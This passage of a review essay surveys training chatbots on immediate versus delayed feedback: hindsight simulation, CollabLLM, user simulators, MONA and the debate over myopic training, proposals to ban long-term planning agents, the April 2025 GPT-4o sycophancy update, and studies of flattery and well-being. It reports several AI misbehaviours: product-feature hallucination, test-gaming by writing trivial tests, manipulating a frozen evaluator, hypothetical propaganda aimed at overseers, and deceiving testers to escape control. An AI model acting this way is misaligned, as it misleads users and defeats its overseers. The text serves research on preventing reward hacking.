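Liang and colleagues then tested the Llama-3-8B chatbots, trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. They used ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each. Participants received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, read the chatbot's pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep or return the product. The regret rate is how often buyers returned it.

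| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the best evidence for the argument. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the time of use, although one had a hallucination rate of 80% and the other 0%. A company could therefore switch to the honest chatbot with almost no loss in immediate ratings. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

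Two hundred people rated the service, but they all worked from replies to the same ten scenarios, so the result could depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers drew. Participants also spent no money and did not need the product. Non-buyers received no new information before their second rating, so they would not have known to lower it if the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

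### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Other researchers simulate a nearer future, the rest of the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that models trained on single replies tend to answer a vague request immediately when a question would have helped more. For a reply $m$, a conversation so far $h$ and a user's goal $g$, they define the *multiturn-aware reward*

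$$\text{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid h,m)}\big[R^{*}(h,m,f\mid g)\big],$$

where $f$ is one way the conversation might continue and $R^{*}$ scores the conversation as a whole. The score starts from how well the final document, program or answer does against a reference or a test. It adds a judge model's rating of engagement, from 0 to 1, and subtracts a penalty for length, which is also capped at 1. For code and mathematics the penalty is 0.0005 per token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses half a point.

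GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It is given the goal and instructed to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. For each candidate reply, the researchers simulate three continuations of up to two further turns and average their scores.

In one case, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A supplies finished code that also removes common words, which the user did not request. Reply B asks which method the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A because it looks complete. Both replies score zero on a test of correctness, since A's code is wrong and B contains none. After two more simulated turns, B's question has led to a correct program, and B scores much higher.

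Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on this reward and compared it with the original model and with a version that had instructions to ask questions:

| Task and measure | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained on future turns (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share of tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
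| Documents: interactivity, rated by a judge model | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative, and the absolute gains are a few points. Interactivity rose most, but the training reward already included a judge's rating of interactivity, so the rise is weaker evidence that the model became more helpful. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also learned to ask too often, failing to answer 28% of clear questions directly, up from 10%.

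Real users still preferred CollabLLM to the original model in a study of 201 people who each wrote a document with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and the work took 10.4% less time. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the original model fell while ratings of CollabLLM rose. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and a CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information.

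CollabLLM lengthens the episode by a few turns, which catches misunderstandings that come out in conversation. It would not necessarily catch the false claim about the television, because two simulated turns end long before delivery. Unless the reward includes a reference answer, the claim scores highly if the customer stays pleased for those two turns.

### Whether a simulated user behaves like a real one

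Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested the simulated user by training copies of one small assistant in simulated conversations and changing only the model that played the user. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Judge models, given the user's intent, scored each whole conversation.

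Then 283 people wrote texts with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained against the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained against the simulator built from real messages won 58.1%.

The assistant trained with the role-player learned to do well with that simulator in particular. Its score there rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but with the more realistic simulator it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained on realistic users. Suh and colleagues attribute this to role-players being too cooperative and predictable, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Using a larger model for the role-playing did not make it significantly more useful for training, but a larger simulator trained on real messages did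 produce a better assistant.

These results are hard to reconcile with CollabLLM's, because Suh and colleagues followed the same study protocol and found no benefit from role-play. The experiments used different base models and rewards. CollabLLM's reward included a check against a reference solution, which may have kept training effective even when the simulated user was unrealistic. Comparing the two rewards on the same model would settle this, but nobody has done so.

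Several later projects try to improve the simulator or get more information from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train the simulator to write messages that a judge model cannot distinguish from those of a particular user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the simulated user's own ratings, averaged over the conversation, as the reward. It reports that this produces better assistants than using an outside judge, with less computation. *MIMESIS* (2026) also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies.

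Emotional-support chatbots are another application. *EIBench* (2026) bases its main reward on the simulated user's state at the end of the conversation and gives extra credit to turns that leave the user less upset or more willing to engage. *MICA* (2026) rewards the improvement after each reply instead of the level reached, because otherwise a poor reply late in a good conversation would score well. Both rewards depend on the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, which a comforting falsehood can improve. This is the quantity $z$ that Liang and colleagues did not trust as a guide to outcomes.

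Liang and colleagues also used a role-playing customer, but its task was easier because it mainly had to choose among three products or none. They compared it with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but statistically compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%.

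### Consequences that take months

The product data already stated whether a television had 8K resolution, so the simulation hardly had to predict what the buyer would find on delivery. The experiments are therefore good evidence that hindsight helps when the simulated outcome is accurate, but they barely test the claim that it helps when the world model is wrong. The effects of advice to leave a job are much harder to simulate, because they depend on the new employer and the person's savings and family, and may take years to become clear. A rater who reads a simulated account of those years is still judging a forecast, although the chatbot did not write it.

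The models are also old. Llama-2-7B was already a year old when Liang and colleagues first presented the method at a workshop in 2024. A current model might seldom misreport a product list it has been given, but it could still learn to mislead in ways that are harder to notice, such as the omission in the dishwasher case. The experiments do not show how often hindsight would correct that in a stronger system. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models improve. That is plausible for shopping, but better general prediction may not help much with one person's marriage or career.

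Ratings collected after the real consequences don't require a world model. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again when a related e-mail arrives. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, and one of them replied that the policy had been repealed.

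This study is very small, and homework made up 69% of the conversations it captured. The fall in trust is barely significant (p = 0.045) and is the only significant result among the five qualities compared, so it could be due to chance. Being asked twice may also make people more critical, as one participant reported. The study does show that the ratings can be collected during ordinary use, though with a delay of about two days.

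Ratings based on real outcomes also depend on luck. People may mark down sound advice after bad luck, or praise a foolish risk that happened to succeed. A simulation can sample many outcomes for the same advice and average the ratings, but a person lives through only one. A developer with enough users could average across people who received similar advice, though few personal decisions are alike. Even a perfect record of outcomes would not settle whether a person's later self can fairly judge the earlier self's choice. Farquhar and colleagues object to including outcomes in the reward at all.

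## The view that the optimiser should stay short-sighted and an overseer should look ahead

A system that learns from outcomes can find its own ways to achieve them. If the measure of the outcome is slightly wrong, training favours strategies that exploit the error, and people may not recognise those strategies as bad. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move, but most rewards only approximate what people want, so a strange plan that earns a high reward may be either a discovery or reward hacking.

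Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, which fails if nobody notices. *Single-step reward hacking* is one undesired action that scores highly, such as a flattering reply. *Multi-step reward hacking* is a strategy that needs at least two actions to get the high return, such as weakening a check and later exploiting the gap. It is usually harder to catch, because early actions can corrupt the evaluation of later ones and a long sequence can lead into situations that no person has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want to remove the incentive for multi-step hacking, even where no overseer could detect it, and leave single-step hacking to other methods.

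### Approval in place of later rewards

Their method is called MONA, for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the expected return over the rest of the episode. In a situation $s_t$, MONA instead looks for the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. No later reward appears in the formula, so γ is effectively 0 and all the foresight has to come from the overseer. The teacher gave this kind of approval when rating the advice about the study plan, expecting ten better days to follow.

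The overseer has to base its approval on a forecast of the action's consequences. It may ask the agent to explain the action, commission a research team or spend weeks thinking, but it may not wait to see the action's results and score those. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer.

How well the agent performs depends on the quality of the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward from acting perfectly after the action, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the expected future reward when a particular expert takes over after the action, the resulting policy does at least as well as that expert. Spotify and Meta use this same one-step policy improvement in their recommenders, but they estimate later value from records of what users did, whereas MONA uses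 the overseer's judgement.

The paper's Theorem 3.1 states that an agent choosing an action under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while under MONA it has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Later rewards do not count under MONA, so no such path passes through later states.

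The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. It also describes only what training rewards, which does not determine how the agent will behave. An agent could acquire long-range goals in some other way, or complete a multi-step hack by accident because each step earned approval.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The main experiment models a developer who cannot fully check an agent's work and relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. The agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It receives a programming problem in ordinary language and acts twice:

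1. It writes ten tests, each consisting of an input and the output that a correct program should return. Another copy of the model scores each test, giving 1 if the input is valid and the output correct, and 0.3 if only one of these holds. The scoring instructions ignore coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests examine.
2. It writes a program. The reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a penalty for long code.

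The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. To measure the true reward, the researchers ran the programs on separate, high-quality tests that the agent never saw. They used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Gemini could already solve most problems like these, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer", which left room for improvement.

Both methods received identical feedback, but ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later score, which favours easy tests. In an invented example that leaves out the length penalty, thorough tests score 0.9 and the program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. With the test score weighted at 0.1, the thorough tests have a return of 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 and the trivial ones 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests.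 MONA trains the test-writing step on the test score alone (0.09 against 0.08), so it favours the thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each training method ten times with different random seeds, which vary the order of the problems and the model's random choices. On average, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, based on the agent's own tests, but a lower true reward, based on the hidden tests. They plotted the results as curves, without giving final averages.

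The agents' outputs show how the gap developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinarily trained agent's tests were already narrower. By about step 500, it answered a sorting problem with ten copies of the same test, which used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned a constant. For the sorting problem, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Both agents had tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

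The reason the MONA agent avoided trivial tests is less obvious, since a trivial test can be correct and earn full marks. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's authors, about this. Lindner thought that the scoring model, though instructed to check correctness, probably also preferred more thorough tests. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

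This weakens the result somewhat. Short-sighted training removed the reason to write bad tests, but something else had to favour good ones, in this case probably an unplanned preference in the scoring model. Lindner considers this realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten copies of one test odd without knowing what the agent stood to gain. If that is right, an overseer can prevent a hack without understanding it, as long as the preparation for the hack looks slightly worse than honest work.

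Single-step hacking remained possible. In the second step, an agent can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Such programs did occur, but the length penalty discouraged them. Lindner argues for MONA on the grounds that a developer can find and correct such a trick more easily when it fits inside one step.

### From a perfect overseer to a learned one

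In the second environment, the same language model summarises loan applications and then decides on them. Ordinary training again produced reward hacking, but MONA did not. The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which an agent has up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole, and the two methods differed in the same way there.

The grid world is simple enough for researchers to vary the horizon and the overseer's accuracy separately. Between MONA and ordinary training, they tried versions that add up a fixed number of real rewards before adding the approval. Longer horizons tended to make the agent better at the task but also more likely to hack the reward. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, though even with very noisy approval some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The trend has exceptions, such as a small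 problem Farquhar and colleagues construct in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

They also ran three trials starting with an agent that already hacked the reward in every episode. The results were similar, and MONA trained the agent to do the task properly. This is useful evidence that the method changes what training reinforces, because a failure to discover the hack can't explain the result when the agent was already using it.

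In most of these tests, the approval came from an *oracle*, a calculation based on a policy that already performs the task as intended. Real overseers have no such policy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the oracle with approval learned from examples. Two simple models estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the difference between these estimates served as the reward.

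| Training in Camera Dropbox | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with oracle approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data the original team had released, so they confirm the published contrast but aren't a new run of the experiment. The third row comes from a short pilot of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to hack the reward, so the 0% in that row is weak evidence of safety. The 11.9% is equally weak evidence that learned approval can't work. Heath acknowledges that longer training might produce a capable agent or bring the hacking back.

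### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against short-sighted training, and Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, defended it.

Ngo first objected that myopic training would make agents harder to train. Suppose an agent sends an e-mail on someone's behalf. Under ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply and reward the agent if the reply is good. Under myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether the e-mail was a good idea. The overseer must therefore already understand every method the agent is supposed to learn. Ngo thought training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades, because somebody would have had to know the value of each move.

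Shah replied that someone has to forecast an action's consequences in any case, since nobody can wait a century to score it. He would rather have the overseer do this than an agent whose aims nobody can verify. He also expected overseers to have help. For example, two AI systems could debate an action in front of a human judge, and together the three might know more than the agent in training.

Lindner also says in the interview with Filan that judging is easier than inventing. He often recognises an excellent research proposal that he would not have thought of himself, so his approval could train an agent to do better research than his own. Filan suggested testing this in Go by training a program on the approval of a system that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far the program surpassed that level. An experiment like this would measure how much performance is lost by keeping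 the optimiser short-sighted, which both sides have so far estimated by intuition.

Ngo also argued that short-sighted training does not produce short-sighted thinking. If the overseer approves of actions with good long-term results, the agent does best by working out which actions have them, as an ordinary agent does. A designer can use essentially the same conversion as Pitis to turn any approval function into an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal.

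Shah accepted that such agents may think far ahead, and based his case on the effect of small mistakes instead. He argued that a small error in a reward for outcomes can make a disastrous plan score highest, because training searches for whatever exploits the error, and that a small error in approval is much less likely to do this. His example was an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and drove in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. A person who had to approve each turn of the boat would not have approved of the circling.

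Ngo doubted that the difference would survive once the approval was good enough to train a capable agent. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, while an overseer rates each paragraph by whether the book will be a bestseller. To rate the opening, the overseer has to imagine how the book continues. If the agent plans to include persuasive propaganda in favour of AI, an overseer who imagines the book in detail may be persuaded by it and approve of the opening. An overseer who cannot imagine the book in that much detail is safe from the propaganda, but also cannot judge other plans that depend on detail, such as a rocket design.

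When Filan raised this example, Lindner conceded that a manipulative agent of this kind could be optimal under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to produce one, because training changes the agent gradually and the early steps towards such a plan would earn no extra approval. Filan replied that the danger arises when the overseer foresees that a plan will end well by the usual measure but does not foresee the bad means it uses. An overseer who foresees neither would give the plan no special approval, and one who foresees both would disapprove of it. Lindner agreed, and thought the dangerous case was rare. He accepted that a prediction market could produce it, since some traders might realise that a plan leads to a high score and bet accordingly.

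Ngo and Shah largely agreed that they differ on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks people do this constantly, through habits and rules. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and they don't reach that judgment by counting lives. Ngo expects that no such rule will cover a really new strategy, so the overseer will have to forecast its results, and the actual results would then be better evidence than the forecast.

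An overseer can judge some advice to users without predicting its consequences, for example by marking down flattery or a recommendation that leaves out a cheaper dishwasher. But no similar rule determines whether a particular person should leave a job, so the overseer has to make a forecast, which may be little better than the user's own.

When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of that year. They would first improve monitoring, because people could still detect most reward hacking and its consequences were limited. They see a use for MONA where a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures, or where agents become so capable that nobody can rely on detecting their failures.

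### Limiting long-term planning by law

MONA is voluntary, and a developer who expects better results from a longer horizon has a reason not to use it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose taking that choice away from developers. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The article argues that an agent that plans over a long period has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because human interference could stop it from reaching its goal.

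Cohen and colleagues think that pre-release testing, the usual safeguard against dangerous products, is unlikely to reveal the danger of a sufficiently capable long-term planner, since an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well during it. They would therefore prohibit developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting, so that authorities can find out about unlawful development.

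The ban applies only above some level of capability. Spotify's recommender counts 60 days of listening, a far longer horizon than in most chatbot training, but it can only choose podcasts. A MONA agent would be a harder case. Its training counts only one step, yet it can carry out long plans that an overseer approves. If Ngo is right, it may also reason about distant consequences to win that approval. A legislator would have to decide whether to restrict the horizon used in training or the planning itself.

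No legislature appears to have adopted the prohibition. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) notes that existing rules often use computing power as a proxy for potential harm. A computing threshold treats two equally large models alike, even if one learned from single replies and the other from tasks lasting a month. Regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, as the title proposes, would come closer to addressing Cohen and colleagues' concern.

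### What the overseer may see

MONA keeps outcomes from the judge because an agent can make an outcome look good, whereas RLHS, the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, shows the judge a simulated outcome because the AI's advice can distort their forecast.

An experiment with the loan environment supports MONA's rule, because multi-step reward hacking returned when approval depended on results, even with one-step training. After the agent's first step, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task, and they used the resulting score as the approval for that step. The agent learned to influence what the frozen copy would decide.

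Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the plan |
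| A prediction market or expert team makes the forecast | It may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack produces it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation, and the result counts | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the result counts | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the result counts | This is ordinary training |

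They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. RLHS is closest to the fourth option, because a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice and then rates that advice by the simulated result. The drawback in that row resembles the extended warranty problem, where a flawed simulation overrates the warranties.

However, the two methods address different failures. The false claim that a television has 8K resolution is single-step reward hacking, since one reply earns a high rating it does not deserve. MONA would not prevent it, because if the customer is the overseer, believing the claim makes the customer expect the reply to be more useful. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot cure sycophancy within a single answer, and they leave that problem to *scalable oversight*, which means giving overseers better tools and assistance. RLHS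 does not address an agent that spends many steps preparing a result that will still look good afterwards.

The choice is less stark for most chatbots, because they are usually trained with a short horizon already. Lindner told Filan that current RLHF is "kind of MONA already", because developers usually optimise one response at a time. The main weakness of such a chatbot is the judge, which hindsight improves. MONA's restriction matters more for agents that act many times before anyone scores the result.

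A developer could combine the methods by choosing the length of a step. MONA bars rewards from later steps, but the overseer can examine everything that happens within the current one. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the step as long as the overseer can evaluate accurately, and Lindner adds that it should be too short for the agent to cause irreversible harm. He suggests that someone judge a research agent's approach after an hour of work, instead of its result after a day. For a chatbot, a step could be a whole conversation. The overseer would then see misunderstandings that emerge in later turns, as in CollabLLM, but the agent would gain nothing from setting up future conversations.

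Developers could also use outcomes to check the overseer without including them in the agent's reward. Suppose a company trains a career-advice chatbot on the forecasts of experienced counsellors and asks a sample of users a year later how the advice turned out. If users often regret advice that the counsellors approved, the company can retrain or replace the counsellors before the next round of training. Some information about outcomes would still reach the chatbot, and frequent corrections would gradually turn the scheme into training on outcomes. But people would see each correction before it took effect, and a plan that fooled the users in the sample would not automatically earn a reward. The published experiments test MONA and RLHS separately, so it is unknown how well such a scheme would work.

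## How far user satisfaction and later welfare come apart

Hindsight ratings, long-run measurements and far-sighted overseers all cost more than a thumbs-up. The expense makes sense only if what pleases people now often differs from what is good for them later, and if a change in training would help. This argument combines three claims:

- **Divergence.** Answers that people like more can leave them no better off, or worse off, than answers they like less.
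- **Training as the cause.** Chatbots give such answers because developers train them on immediate feedback.
- **A longer-term signal as the remedy.** Training on later outcomes or later ratings would reduce the problem.

Whether satisfaction and later welfare diverge, whether training on approval causes the divergence, and whether a longer-term training signal would fix it are separate questions. A chatbot that writes a student's essays may please the student and keep them from learning to write. This can happen even if the chatbot was never trained on approval, since any tool that does the work has the same effect. Rewarding the chatbot for the student's exam marks might still produce one that teaches, so a longer-term signal could work even where approval training was not the cause. Where approval training is the cause, a longer-term signal could still fail because it is too noisy or measures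 the wrong thing. Most published studies test only whether satisfaction and later welfare diverge.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

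OpenAI scores each response in training with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

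A hypothetical example shows how giving the thumbs signal more weight can change which answer wins, even if both signals' scores stay the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The answers tie when the thumbs signal's weight is one third.

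OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The new version generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The user trial could hardly have exposed a flaw in the new reward, because both relied on users' approval. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

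By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. These are mostly changes to testing, and they do not include the heavier weight on long-term satisfaction that OpenAI had promised three days earlier.

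The episode is the best public evidence from a deployed chatbot that training on immediate feedback causes flattery. But it is one case in which several changes happened at once, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version that differed only in the thumbs signal. OpenAI also did not report what happened to people who followed the model's advice. Feedback from the wider public helped reveal the fault within two days of the full release, after the test group's reactions had failed to reveal it.

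### What one conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

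The researchers then ran two randomised experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot. Half the chatbots affirmed what the person had done and the others did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves as more in the right by 1.04 points and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Stanford (2026), announcing the study's publication in *Science*, also reported that users became less empathetic yet still preferred the agreeable AI.

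People preferred the answers that made them less willing to mend a relationship, which is evidence that user satisfaction and later welfare can diverge. However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check who later apologised. They had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

The measured effect of a flattering chatbot also depends on what it is compared with. It may affect people because it affirms them, or because it doesn't offer the criticism that another chatbot would have given. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by using a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering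 chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. The study did not measure the same outcomes as Cheng and colleagues, but its result suggests that some of the effect they found came from the missing criticism.

Other studies of single conversations found benefits. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot led to higher well-being at the time than journaling did, especially when the topic was negative. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, because journaling usually takes a long time to help, and the study does not show whether the improvement lasts.

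In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared chatbots' advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit, in two studies with 210 participants. They ranked the chatbots' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The experts were judging advice meant for other people, so flattery should have swayed them less than it would the person asking. Advice from a model trained partly on approval can therefore be good by an outsider's standards, but the experts did not see what happened to anyone who followed it.

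### What changes over several weeks

Four randomised trials followed people for at least two weeks. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's advice helps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, varied the chatbot's voice and the topic of conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering and neutral chatbots over repeated conversations.

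| Trial | People | Contact with the chatbot | Main comparison | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 in Britain | One 20-minute conversation, with a follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Advice on a personal problem or a chat about hobbies | No difference in well-being |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 in Britain | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | Friend-like or distant behaviour | No difference in emotional or social health, but more distress at parting from the friend-like chatbot |
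| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 in the United States | 12 conversations over three weeks | Flattering or neutral replies | Satisfaction with social life of 5.51 out of 7 with flattery and 5.70 without |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least five minutes a day for four weeks | Text or one of two voices, and three kinds of topic | Small differences in loneliness and dependence |

In the first trial, about 75% of the people who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. More than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. But two to three weeks later, their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. The estimated difference was −0.02 on a combined well-being score, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. Right after the conversation, the advice group had felt slightly worse.

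People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who didn't. Luettgau and colleagues treat this as a correlation, because someone already determined to change may both follow advice and feel better. The same correlation appeared among people who received advice about hobbies. In a randomised comparison, giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised well-being at follow-up slightly, by 0.05, compared with advice given without those details. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. A filter removed potentially harmful replies, which users of most chatbots would have seen.

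This is weak evidence that user satisfaction and later welfare diverge. The advice persuaded people but did them no lasting good, and it did not leave them worse off than the comparison group.

### When liking and wanting separate

Kirk and colleagues tested for a stronger form of divergence, in which people come to want something more while enjoying it less. They used a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in one direction. They varied the vector's strength to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotion and showed personal interest in the user.

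In the first conversation, people rated the friend-like versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because the friend-like versions had become less engaging and the distant ones more so. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage. People who used the friend-like versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points out of 100. After four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used the distant versions.

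The researchers also compared each person's liking and wanting over the month:

| Pattern over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked the chatbot more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |

"Wanting" here means sadness at the end of conversations. Not everyone in the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less was harmed by it or became dependent on it, and some people showed the same pattern with the distant versions. The randomised comparison gives a smaller number, about one more person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friend-like version instead of a distant one. When friend-like behaviour was combined with emotional topics, it was one more person for every 11.

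These results also matter for the remedy, because two long-term signals, delayed ratings and return visits, could train a chatbot in opposite directions. A developer who waited four weeks before asking for a rating would find that the friend-like chatbot had lost most of its appeal, so the later rating would correct an early mistake. A developer who instead rewarded return visits would have reason to favour the friend-like chatbot, because people said they wanted more of that kind of company.

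Engagement and attachment were both highest at moderate levels of warmth, and people reacted against excessive displays of feeling. Training on approval would therefore not necessarily make a chatbot ever more emotional. But the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

### Flattery and other people

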